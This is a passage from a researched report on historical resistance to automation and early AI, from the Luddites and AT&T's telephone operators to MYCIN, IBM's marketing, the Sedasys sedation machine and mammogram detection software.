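English textile workers had no such contract to enforce. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, who included stocking knitters and the croppers who finished woollen cloth, broke machines that threatened their pay or their trade. Mill owners decided what to install, and the government supported them with troops and, from 1812, the death penalty for breaking frames. The croppers lost badly. In Yorkshire, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work in 1817 and another 1,445 had only part-time work, according to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963).

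Farm labourers rose up in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832. Threshing grain by hand had given them work through the winter, and the threshing machine took much of it away. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farms and farm equipment to identify parishes with threshing machines, and compared them with records of the riots. Parishes with machines were roughly twice as likely to have a riot.

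That comparison could mislead if, for instance, farmers bought machines where relations with labourers were already bad. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Heavy soils suit wheat, and the machines were especially useful for wheat, so parishes with heavy soil had more reason to adopt them, however well farmers and labourers got along. These parishes also had more unrest. The method works only if heavy soil did not lead to riots in some other way, for example by making labourers more dependent on a single crop.

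Research found less rioting where labourers could get other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer. The scribes' brief resistance to the printing press fits this pattern.

The courts had 19 of the rioting labourers hanged, and the government transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the riots worked better than most machine-breaking. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the threshing machines did not return on their former scale afterwards. The labourers may have succeeded where the handloom weavers failed partly because farmers had less to gain from machines than mill owners did. Local ratepayers, many of them farmers, had to support labourers who were out of work in winter, so farmers paid back part of what a machine saved them in wages through local taxes.

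### Telephone operators

US telephone operators, most of them young women, connected calls by hand. Their employer, AT&T, controlled most of the network and could decide for itself when to replace them. Between 1920 and 1940 it installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the results in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). AT&T changed over different cities in different years, so they could compare cities that had just lost most of their operator jobs with cities that had not yet lost them. They also linked census records to follow individual operators over time.

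The women already working as operators did worst. Ten years later they were more likely than operators in other cities to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation. The next generation of young women was about as likely to have a job as before, because growth in clerical and service work made up for the lost operator jobs. An average across the whole labour market would have shown little of this harm, because it fell on existing operators.

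The change was also very slow, even though workers could not block it. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to how AT&T was organised. Operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, from billing to the layout of the network, and automation paid off first in large cities. From the dates alone, such a delay could be mistaken for the result of union resistance.

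### What the cases have in common

| Dispute | How it ended | When employers could use the machines | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Buyout | At once | Casual workers and "B" men |
| New York printers, 1974 | Lifetime job guarantees | At once, though the Times took four years to convert | People who might have become printers |
| Railway firemen, 1963 | Attrition, imposed by arbitrators | Gradually, as firemen left | Junior firemen and possible recruits |
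| East Coast ports, 2025 | Ban on full automation, staffing rules for new yard cranes | Months after giving notice; not before late 2030 for full automation | Unclear so far |
| English machine-breakers, 1811–1832 | Defeat and punishment | Soon in textiles, much later on many farms | The workers themselves |
| Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | No bargain | Whenever AT&T was ready | Operators already in the job |

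The union bargains mostly protected people who already had the jobs, and younger workers got little from the dockworkers' fund or the printers' guarantees. This may be less selfish than it looks, because the telephone study suggests that existing workers have the most to lose, while people who have not yet chosen an occupation can choose another one. Whether they find equally good work depends on what else the economy offers, and New York was losing many kinds of blue-collar jobs when its printers settled.

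The three kinds of settlement also divide the risk differently. A buyout lets the employer automate quickly at a known cost, but workers can lose out if the savings are larger than expected. An attrition guarantee protects incomes for longer, but the employer may have to pay workers it doesn't need. A ban gives workers time but no lasting claim on the savings, and they have to win the ban again when the contract ends. The East Coast dockworkers combined a ban with staffing rules and a royalty, so it is hard to tell how much each is worth to them.

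These six cases don't establish a general rule that buyouts work or that bans fail. They are well known partly because they involved long strikes, riots or very large employers. Some US newspapers broke their printers' unions, and others moved to electronic typesetting without much trouble, but the New York dispute gets most of the attention. Employers who gave up on a machine before anyone went on strike are even easier to miss.

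The groups also differed in ways that affected both the terms they won and what happened to them later. A union strong enough to win a guarantee might have protected its members' pay without one. West Coast employers could afford to be generous if they expected trade to grow, and growing trade would have created work for dockworkers under almost any contract. To separate the effect of the settlement from that of the union's strength, a researcher would need to compare many similar workplaces that adopted the same machine on different terms. The threshing-machine and telephone studies compare many places but not different kinds of settlement.

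## How were the first AI systems sold to managers and doctors?

The employers in most of those disputes already wanted the machines, but companies selling the first business computers had to persuade managers to buy them, and the machines affected some managers' own work. IBM, the largest seller, answered their worries by insisting that a computer could not really think. Researchers who later built medical AI had to persuade doctors, and over about fifteen years they moved from programs that told a doctor what to do towards programs that commented on the doctor's own plan.

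### IBM and the "quick moron"

In the late 1950s, IBM researchers programmed the company's 704 computer to play chess and checkers and to prove theorems in geometry, and the press took great interest. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an essay from NCCU, a Taiwanese university, quotes McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, on how IBM reacted. IBM's sales executives feared that customers would find such machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", able to do only what people told it to do.

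This account of what the executives feared probably rests on recollection, because McCorduck relied heavily on interviews with the field's pioneers more than a decade after the events. Retellings have also made the story neater. In NCCU's version, IBM then suspended its AI projects and Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, went to work for competitors in Europe. But *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article (Burck, 1964), described Samuel as a consultant to IBM's director of research, so if he did leave for a competitor, it was not an immediate result of the campaign.

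There is better evidence that IBM tried to calm the public. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) traces this effort to the early 1950s and treats the 1957 film *Desk Set* as part of it. IBM partly sponsored the film and supplied the equipment, operators and training. In the story, an efficiency expert installs a computer in a broadcaster's reference library, and the librarians suspect that it will take their jobs. They are wrong, and the computer malfunctions when a technician confuses Corfu with "curfew". *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* (Mangrum, 2025) describes how the plot came from a 1955 Broadway play, not from IBM.

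In IBM's corporate archives, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about the fear of computers. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, which reports Yood's research, the industry's public relations campaign included testimony before Congress. In 1960, after IBM machines had helped count the votes in an election, the company ran advertisements with the line "Who won the computer battle last night? You did." (reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *1960s*). IBM was therefore reassuring people several years before its chess program existed. The AI research probably worsened a sales problem the company already had.

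Samuel gave Fortune a more careful version of the same message, saying that machines would one day learn from experience and even program other machines, but only after people had shown them how, so people would stay in charge. He may well have believed this, but his checkers program had improved with practice until it consistently beat him. A manager who heard that computers only follow instructions would have learned little about which jobs computers might eventually do.

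### Simon's opposite forecast

By contrast, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* quotes the forecast, along with Simon's expectation that a smaller share of people would work as scientists and executives and a larger share as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers". (A mahout drives elephants.) Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not what employers would choose to do with them, but his date was still badly wrong.

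Simon and IBM were addressing different people. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) argues that similar predictions, which Simon and his colleague Allen Newell presented to a society of operations researchers, helped AI win its funding from the US Defense Department. The prediction that a new field will change everything may please a research sponsor more than a manager who has to approve a purchase, especially if management is among the things that will change. Garvey also thinks that the pioneers' promises added to public fear of unemployment, which would have made IBM's job harder.

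The managers had some reason to worry. Ensmenger finds that computers rarely displaced workers on a large scale in this period, and that most of the resistance came from managers, whose work the new systems often affected most directly. Companies had begun to use computers to control and report on the business, so the computers became a source of power. Yood finds that senior executives were reluctant to give data to the younger managers who ran the computers, because the executives would lose some of their authority.

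Few clerks lost their jobs outright. In a 1961 government study, 20 companies laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer. Yood warns that the figure is a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. The printers' attrition guarantee worked similarly, but the printers had negotiated it.

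It is hard to tell whether IBM's reassurance increased sales. The number of computers in the United States grew from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970, but nobody compared customers who had heard the message with customers who had not. Yood suggests that the image of the "giant brain" was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential. Yood also points out that the early machines were too weak for much beyond simple tasks such as payroll, and that programmers struggled to model even routine business decisions. Those limits, rather than fear, could explain much of the delay.

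By the late 1960s, many buyers were disappointed with what they had bought. Ensmenger cites a 1968 survey in which only half of corporate users were convinced that their computers had paid off. The consulting firm McKinsey reported the same year that computers had done little to solve most companies' main operating and management problems. Some of the managers who had withheld cooperation were protecting their authority, but their doubts about the product were often right.

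### MYCIN, the program that prescribed antibiotics

When general thinking machines failed to appear, AI researchers turned to narrower *expert systems*, which imitate a specialist in one field. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, described them as programs that automatically make decisions in areas such as financial planning, medical diagnosis and mineral exploration. This shift brought AI much closer to the work of particular professions.

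MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was roughly that if an organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6 out of 1, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) explains that the program worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, it first had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treating, so it searched for rules that could settle that question, then for rules that could establish whether their conditions were met. It asked the doctor for any facts it could not work out. It accepted a conclusion when the combined score passed a threshold, then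 looked for drugs that would act against the likely organisms.

Victor Yu and colleagues published a *blinded evaluation* of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten meningitis cases: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, one each from a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight experts in the disease judged every prescription without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. They found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

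MYCIN beat the best human specialist by only two judgements out of 80, so the result is better read as a tie with good specialists than as a victory over them. The low scores for all participants also show how much the experts disagreed with each other. The test covered only ten cases of one disease, so it could not establish how well MYCIN would do on the wider range of infections in a hospital.

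### Why doctors never used it

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care because its designers decided not to offer it to them. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the designers' 1984 book on the project, gives their reasons. Two of the infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building something new. Even so, they could have run a clinical trial with fairly little extra work. They decided against it because they believed doctors would find the program unacceptable for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice.

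A doctor who wanted MYCIN's opinion would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When many people were using the shared research computer, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The designers also suspected that most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for help, although studies of prescribing suggested that they needed it.

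Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge out of date.

The designers had an interest in this explanation because it places the problem in the computer and keyboard rather than in the rules. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits argued that internal medicine is too broad for anyone to write down as rules, and that new rules often interfered with old ones in ways that were hard to predict or repair. Rule-based programs had done better at jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault matters less than a missed diagnosis. On this view, a faster MYCIN might still have been too unreliable to use outside a narrow area. Neither explanation relies much on doctors' fear of losing their jobs.

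### What 146 doctors expected

Edward Shortliffe, who had led the creation of MYCIN, tested that fear more directly with Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 doctors about programs that would give advice on patients. Eighty-five had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. Both groups were probably friendlier to computers than the average American doctor. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty, but thought a national survey would give much the same result.

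The doctors rated each statement on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from −2 to +2.

| Statement about advice programs | Average rating | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| They will reduce the need for specialists | +0.99 | Unlikely |
| They will threaten the doctor's self-image | +0.32 | Somewhat unlikely |
| They will increase government control of doctors' practices | −0.26 | Somewhat likely |
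| They should be able to explain their decisions to doctors | +1.42 | The most important demand |
| They should never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | Not essential |
| They should become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | The least acceptable demand |

(For the three predictions, a positive number means that doctors thought the effect unlikely. For the three demands, it means that they thought the feature important.)

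Teach and Shortliffe concluded that their survey did not support the common idea that doctors opposed these programs because they feared for their jobs and prestige. The doctors accepted an average of 5.5 of the eight uses of computers described in the survey. They did not insist on perfect accuracy, though that would have been an easy way to rule out every program. Surgeons accepted the fewest uses, about 4.4, compared with 6.0 for doctors in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics. Yet a program that advised on diagnosis and drugs would have threatened surgeons' income less than that of most other doctors.

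The survey does not fully rule out that doctors felt threatened by AI. Those surveyed did not expect programs to replace specialists, so their lack of concern is weak evidence of how they would react to a program that could. They were also more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that would take over work doctors traditionally did themselves. Teach and Shortliffe compared two inventions of the time. Doctors had welcomed the CT scanner, which gave them better information but left them in charge of the patient. They had mostly not adopted automated systems for taking medical histories, even though these were accurate and reliable, and the researchers suspected that doctors saw them as a threat to a traditional part of the job.

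The refusal to make a program the standard of practice also has more than one possible explanation. Doctors may have been protecting their jurisdiction, since a profession that lets a machine define good practice gives up part of its claim to authority. Or they may have been worried about liability, because a doctor who departed from the official standard for a good reason would then be easier to sue. Self-interest is not the obvious explanation for every such answer. The doctors agreed, with an average of +0.46, that programs should not reduce the need for specialists, but the 29 people at the tutorial who were not doctors agreed more strongly, at +0.70.

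The tutorial suggested that educating professionals does not necessarily win them over. Half of the doctors who attended filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They reported understanding about 25 computing concepts, up from 15, but they were not significantly more willing to accept the programs, and their expectations changed little. Having learned what a good program might do, they demanded more of one, and their average score for demands rose from +0.44 to +0.72.

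### Programs that left the doctor in charge

The Stanford team designed its next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the routine of a cancer clinic. Doctors there treated many patients under written chemotherapy plans and filled in a paper form at each visit. ONCOCIN put the form on a screen, recommended a dose and let the doctor change it. Using the terminal took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork, and a 21-key pad spared doctors most of the typing. The team introduced the program in May 1981, at first on three mornings a week, and told the doctors in training sessions that they had the final decision.

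The doctors' complaints were about convenience and authority. Doctors disliked being interrupted for extra information, so the designers moved those questions later in the form and made them optional. They also disliked having to justify small changes to a recommended dose, such as when a different pill size would suit the patient better. The designers asked the cancer specialists on the team for a range within which a change did not matter, and the program stopped requiring reasons for changes in that range. The most popular addition was a printer for the notes from each visit, which doctors would otherwise have had to dictate.

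Perry Miller, a doctor and computer scientist at Yale, went further with what he called *critiquing systems*. The doctor proposes a treatment, and the program then comments on its risks and possible alternatives. Miller's first such program, ATTENDING, critiqued anaesthesia plans. The Stanford team was also experimenting with a version of ONCOCIN that would critique the doctor's plan. Critiquing had technical as well as social appeal. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits noted that it is far easier for a program to check whether a plan is reasonable than to create one.

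A program that responds only after the doctor has made a plan can catch mistakes, but it cannot save the time spent making the plan, so a hospital could not use it to employ fewer doctors. This made it less threatening to doctors and less valuable to employers who wanted savings. The sellers of many of today's AI "assistants" promise both to leave the doctor in control and to save money.

Randolph Miller, who was not part of the Yale project, and Fred Masarie reached a similar conclusion about diagnosis. In a 1990 article they announced the demise of the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor enters the facts of a case and waits passively for the answer. They argued that a doctor who has met the patient knows things that no program has been told, and should therefore steer the program and judge its output. INTERNIST-1, a large diagnostic program that Randolph Miller had helped to build,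 had largely followed the Greek Oracle model. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, offered the same store of facts about diseases as a set of tools that the doctor could use in any order. Schwartz and colleagues thought such a database could be more useful than a textbook because it recorded how often each symptom occurred in each disease. But the program's lists of possible diagnoses were usually so long that they served mainly to remind doctors of what they might have overlooked.

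### Threat or inconvenience?

There is stronger evidence that inconvenience kept doctors from using these early medical programs than that professional threat did. An hour at a slow terminal would have put off even a doctor with no fear of computers, and the ONCOCIN team saw the program become more attractive to doctors when it started to save them a chore. The case for threat rests mainly on the neglected history-taking systems, but Teach and Shortliffe only suspected that threat was the reason for the neglect, and those systems may also have had practical faults.

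Most of the redesigns made programs both easier to use and less threatening. ONCOCIN was quick, but it also applied treatment plans that the doctors had already agreed to follow and let them overrule it. Its acceptance therefore doesn't show whether ease of use or the reduced threat mattered more. Finding out would require a product that was quick, approved as safe and easy to fit into the day, but that clearly did work that specialists were paid to do.

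## Why did the automated sedation machine fail?

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, let a gastroenterologist (a specialist in the digestive system) and a nurse sedate a patient with propofol, a fast-acting drug. US patients almost always received propofol from an anaesthetist, meaning a doctor or nurse trained in general anaesthesia. The machine cost $150 to $200 per use, while an anaesthetist could cost up to $2,000.

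Johnson & Johnson launched Sedasys in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* partly attributed its slow sales to a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). The ASA did oppose the machine, but Sedasys had other problems that might have made it fail anyway.

### How the machine worked

The gastroenterologist chose an infusion rate for the propofol. The machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. The team could add a small dose for a painful moment, but no more than once every 90 seconds. They also had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate. For a patient weighing 80 kg, the highest starting rate was 6 mg a minute and each extra dose was 20 mg.

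The machine's sensors tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. A recorded voice and a vibration also prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and a slow response suggested that the sedation was getting too deep. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the machine paused the propofol if blood oxygen fell to 92%, then resumed at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or the patient stopped breathing, it stopped the drug until someone restarted it. It also turned up the patient's oxygen supply.

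The machine could lower the dose automatically, but only a person could raise it. It was designed for moderate sedation, in which a patient is drowsy but still responds to a voice or a touch. Anaesthetists typically use propofol for deep sedation.

### What the main trial found

In 2007, researchers at eight centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual drugs, midazolam (a sedative that wears off slowly) and an opioid. About 720 had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and the rest had an upper endoscopy, in which the camera goes down the throat. NEJM Clinician noted that the trial was industry-funded and open-label, meaning the doctors knew which treatment each patient received.

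The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%.

| Result | Sedasys | Usual drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen shortfall in colonoscopy (percentage points × seconds) | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen shortfall in upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Colonoscopy patients with low oxygen for more than 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Colonoscopy patients who stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
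| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction in colonoscopy, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |

The oxygen result was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two centres had far more oxygen problems in both groups than the other centres did, but the colonoscopy result held up when the FDA excluded those two centres. Patients stopped breathing about equally often with either treatment, so some of the machine's advantage may have come from its automatic oxygen supply rather than gentler sedation.

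Johnson & Johnson announced in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". The FDA listed more frequent oversedation as the machine's risk. The two statements are compatible, because Sedasys patients were more often sedated too deeply but less often short of oxygen. No Sedasys patient died or went to hospital during the trial.

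### Five years at the FDA

Johnson & Johnson applied for approval in March 2008. On 28 May 2009 the FDA's outside advisers on anaesthesia devices voted 8 to 2 in favour, with conditions. All ten wanted one person in the room whose only job was to watch the machine and manage the patient's breathing. Most also wanted special training for users and a further study after launch.

FDA staff disagreed with the advisers and told the company in February 2010 that it had not shown the machine to be safe when used by people without training in general anaesthesia. Tsikitas's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the company said it was "disappointed" and appealed. European and Canadian regulators approved the machine that spring.

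Much of the dispute concerned the trial's control group. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of a hearing on the appeal, sets out both positions. Propofol's label already limited the drug to people trained in general anaesthesia, so FDA staff wanted to compare the machine with someone who had that training and gave propofol by hand. They also noted that five Sedasys patients had entered general anaesthesia, compared with one patient on the usual drugs. The company replied that the five episodes were brief, that none of those patients had stopped breathing or run short of oxygen, and that midazolam with an opioid was the right comparison because the machine would replace that combination.

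The company also complained that the FDA had not mentioned putting anaesthetists in the control group before rejecting the machine, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the trade publication Becker's ASC. That would be surprising, because the two sides had met six times between 2002 and 2004, before the first trials.

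The company's trial tested whether a gastroenterologist's team did better with the machine than with its old drugs. It could not show whether patients fare worse when the machine replaces an anaesthetist, which the FDA's version would have tested. Buyers needed to know this too, because the company went on to advertise savings on anaesthetists.

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for healthy or mildly ill adults having one of the two procedures. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, and the FDA expected the company to write that rule into its contract with every buyer. To get the rule lifted, the company had to complete two more studies, one with 866 patients and one with 7,430. The rule could stay in place if there was a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm in the first study, or two rescues by an anaesthesia professional in the second.

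### What the anaesthetists said and did

In 2004, long before the machine reached the FDA, the ASA and the nurse anaesthetists' association said in a statement quoted by the River Cities' Reader that propofol should be given "only by persons trained in the administration of general anesthesia". The ASA later spoke against Sedasys at the FDA's advisory meeting and supported the rejection in 2010. It argued that there was too little safety data, that the sensors had limits and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

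The ASA changed its approach once approval seemed likely. Becker's ASC's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* reports that the ASA set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision, training and the follow-up studies. It later published advice for anaesthetists and for the directors of anaesthesia at hospitals that adopted the machine. Rebecca Twersky, a co-chair of the committee, said "We're not going away" in the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015).

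The anaesthetists had money at stake. One study put spending on anaesthesia for US colonoscopies at $1.1 billion in 2009. But they also had a reasonable safety argument, since no drug reverses propofol and the trial had shown more oversedation with the machine.

Anaesthesiologists were not united against Sedasys. According to KevinMD (2013), a website of essays by doctors, an anaesthesiologist named Randy Hickle had the original idea for the machine, and another, Steven Shafer of Stanford, chaired a panel that guided its development. A third, Talmage Egan, who had received consulting fees from the manufacturer, wrote in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that the machine offered "intriguing opportunities for collaboration between disciplines". *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* (Becker's ASC, 2014) reported that the company announced the launch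 at the annual meeting of the American Society of Anesthesiologists.

### Who would have saved money

An anaesthetist added between $600 and $2,000 to the cost of a colonoscopy, according to Becker's ASC's *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device*. A hospital or clinic could use Sedasys for about $150 each time, without buying the machine. But this saved money only where an anaesthetist had been doing the sedation, and the saving did not necessarily go to the hospital or clinic.

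| What the facility used before | What it gained from Sedasys | What it gave up or paid |
|---|---|---|
| An anaesthetist | Freedom from scheduling one for each case | About $150 a case, and deep sedation |
| Midazolam, given by its own team | Faster recovery and more satisfied doctors | About $150 a case, and an anaesthesia professional on site |

US insurers usually paid anaesthetists separately, so insurers or patients would have kept most of the saving in the first case. The facility and the gastroenterologist would not automatically have received it. Some endoscopy centres made money from anaesthetists' fees. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department warned that some such arrangements could break the anti-kickback law.

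At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, one of four US hospitals with the machine by May 2015, the gastroenterologist Michael Basista had usually sedated patients with a drug such as midazolam, so the hospital had to find its benefit elsewhere. It hoped to raise the number of colonoscopies in each room from the usual 15 a day to 17 or 18, and was considering cutting a nursing shift in the recovery area. Sedasys fees were $150 per procedure, or $2,550 a day for a room doing 17 colonoscopies. To cover those fees, the two extra procedures would each have to bring in $1,275 above their other costs, or less if the hospital saved money on nurses. That might be possible at a busy hospital with a waiting list, but not at a clinic that already had empty slots.

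### Did the profession kill it?

The *Case study* of Sedasys by the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gives "no market demand" as the root cause of the failure. Under that heading it lists both the ASA's opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could do. These are different causes, since hospitals might not have wanted the product, or might have wanted it but met resistance from their anaesthetists.

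There is some direct evidence of resistance inside hospitals. Joseph Sferra, vice president of surgical services at a hospital in Toledo, had to overcome staff objections before the hospital could adopt the machine. The FDA's on-site rule may have made such objections more common, because it limited sales to places where anaesthetists already worked and could influence the decision. The rule also excluded clinics with no anaesthetist, where the machine would have given patients a drug they could not otherwise get.

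It is harder to show that the ASA was responsible for the rule, because a cautious regulator might well have imposed it without hearing from anaesthetists. FDA staff made arguments similar to the ASA's, but they could point to the 12 oversedated patients in the company's trial. The advisers had also asked for extra safeguards while voting for approval.

The machine's light sedation was probably a bigger obstacle. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) blamed the failure on a machine that could reduce sedation but not deepen it, a dosing schedule too slow for quick procedures, and a limit of moderate sedation that satisfied neither patients nor doctors. It did not mention the ASA's campaign. Mahmoud and Mason are both anaesthesiologists, so they had a reason to blame the product, but others had predicted the problem before the launch. *SEDASYS®,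 airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) warned that these procedures often require deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

The complaint about speed is understandable, because procedures in the company's early trials lasted about seven minutes on average, and the first dose alone took three. A doctor who then found the patient too awake could raise the rate only once every three minutes.

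The best evidence against this explanation comes from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,677 colonoscopies with the machine. Only four patients (0.1%) were markedly agitated or uncomfortable because of too little sedation. Doctors completed 98.8% of the procedures, close to the 99.0% completed with midazolam the year before, and average recovery time fell from 46 minutes to 31. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, but no patient suffered serious harm from the sedation.

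These doctors had chosen the machine, and five of the study's authors had been consultants for its maker. They also gave much more propofol than the doctors in the 2007 trial, an average of 251 mg per colonoscopy compared with 105 mg, partly because they gradually stopped giving an opioid first. Still, the study suggests that a motivated team could make the sedation deep enough for colonoscopy, but had to give more propofol than the machine's designers had expected. Lin and colleagues also did about 900 upper endoscopies with Sedasys, but left them for a separate paper because they posed "unique challenges".

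Demand for propofol was growing quickly, but anaesthetists were meeting it. The share of US outpatient colonoscopies involving anaesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Many gastroenterologists must have grown used to deeply sedated patients while the company was still arguing with the FDA. The years of delay therefore probably did more damage than the ASA's later guidelines. It is unclear whether the ASA's lobbying lengthened the delay, but if it did, the ASA deserves some of the blame for the failure.

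The narrow list of approved procedures can't explain much of the failure by itself. Johnson & Johnson estimated that 15 million US patients a year were candidates for those procedures. If the machine had sedated a tenth of them at $150 each, it would have earned about $225 million a year. The on-site rule was a tighter limit. Follow-up studies could have ended that rule, but they needed 8,296 patients, which was a lot for a machine in four hospitals.

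Johnson & Johnson was already cutting back when it decided to withdraw Sedasys. It had recently announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business, and a spokesperson explained the withdrawal as a choice to invest in "high growth" products, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. A smaller company with nothing else to sell might have kept going for longer than 17 months, but better sales would probably have saved Sedasys from the cuts.

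The machine was already hard to sell and the anaesthetists made it harder, but the evidence does not support the claim that they caused its failure. Facilities that already had anaesthetists would have got lighter sedation and little of the saving, while those without them often could not use the machine at all.

### Mammogram software that radiologists were paid to use

Computer-aided detection for mammograms, by contrast, spread widely even though it did not make radiologists more accurate. The software marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray so the radiologist can look at them again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for mammograms that used the software. By 2008 US radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

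Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) tested whether computer-aided detection software helped radiologists read mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The study covered 271 radiologists, who read about 496,000 mammograms with the software and 130,000 without it between 2003 and 2009. They found 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were significantly lower with the software.

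The women were not randomly assigned, so the software may have been used more often on difficult images. But with so many mammograms, a benefit large enough to justify the software's cost should have appeared.

The extra payment probably helped the software spread, though radiologists had other reasons to use it. Early studies had been encouraging, and a radiologist who missed a cancer could expect a lawsuit. The software also took no work away from radiologists, because they still read every image.

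In Britain, by contrast, two readers usually check each mammogram, so similar software could have replaced one of them. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a trial of about 31,000 women. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, although the single reader called back slightly more healthy women. The national screening programme still kept its second reader. Resistance from radiologists may be one reason, but the programme also received no extra fee for using the software and had to consider the additional callbacks.

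### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before a patient notices. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye exams, but many miss them. In 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, a system invented by the retina specialist Michael Abràmoff, to detect this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

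Abràmoff's company sold the system mainly to primary care clinics. Doctors there did not usually examine retinas, so they could offer patients a new test without giving up any of their own work. The company also accepted legal responsibility for the software's errors, which removed one reason for a family doctor to refuse it.

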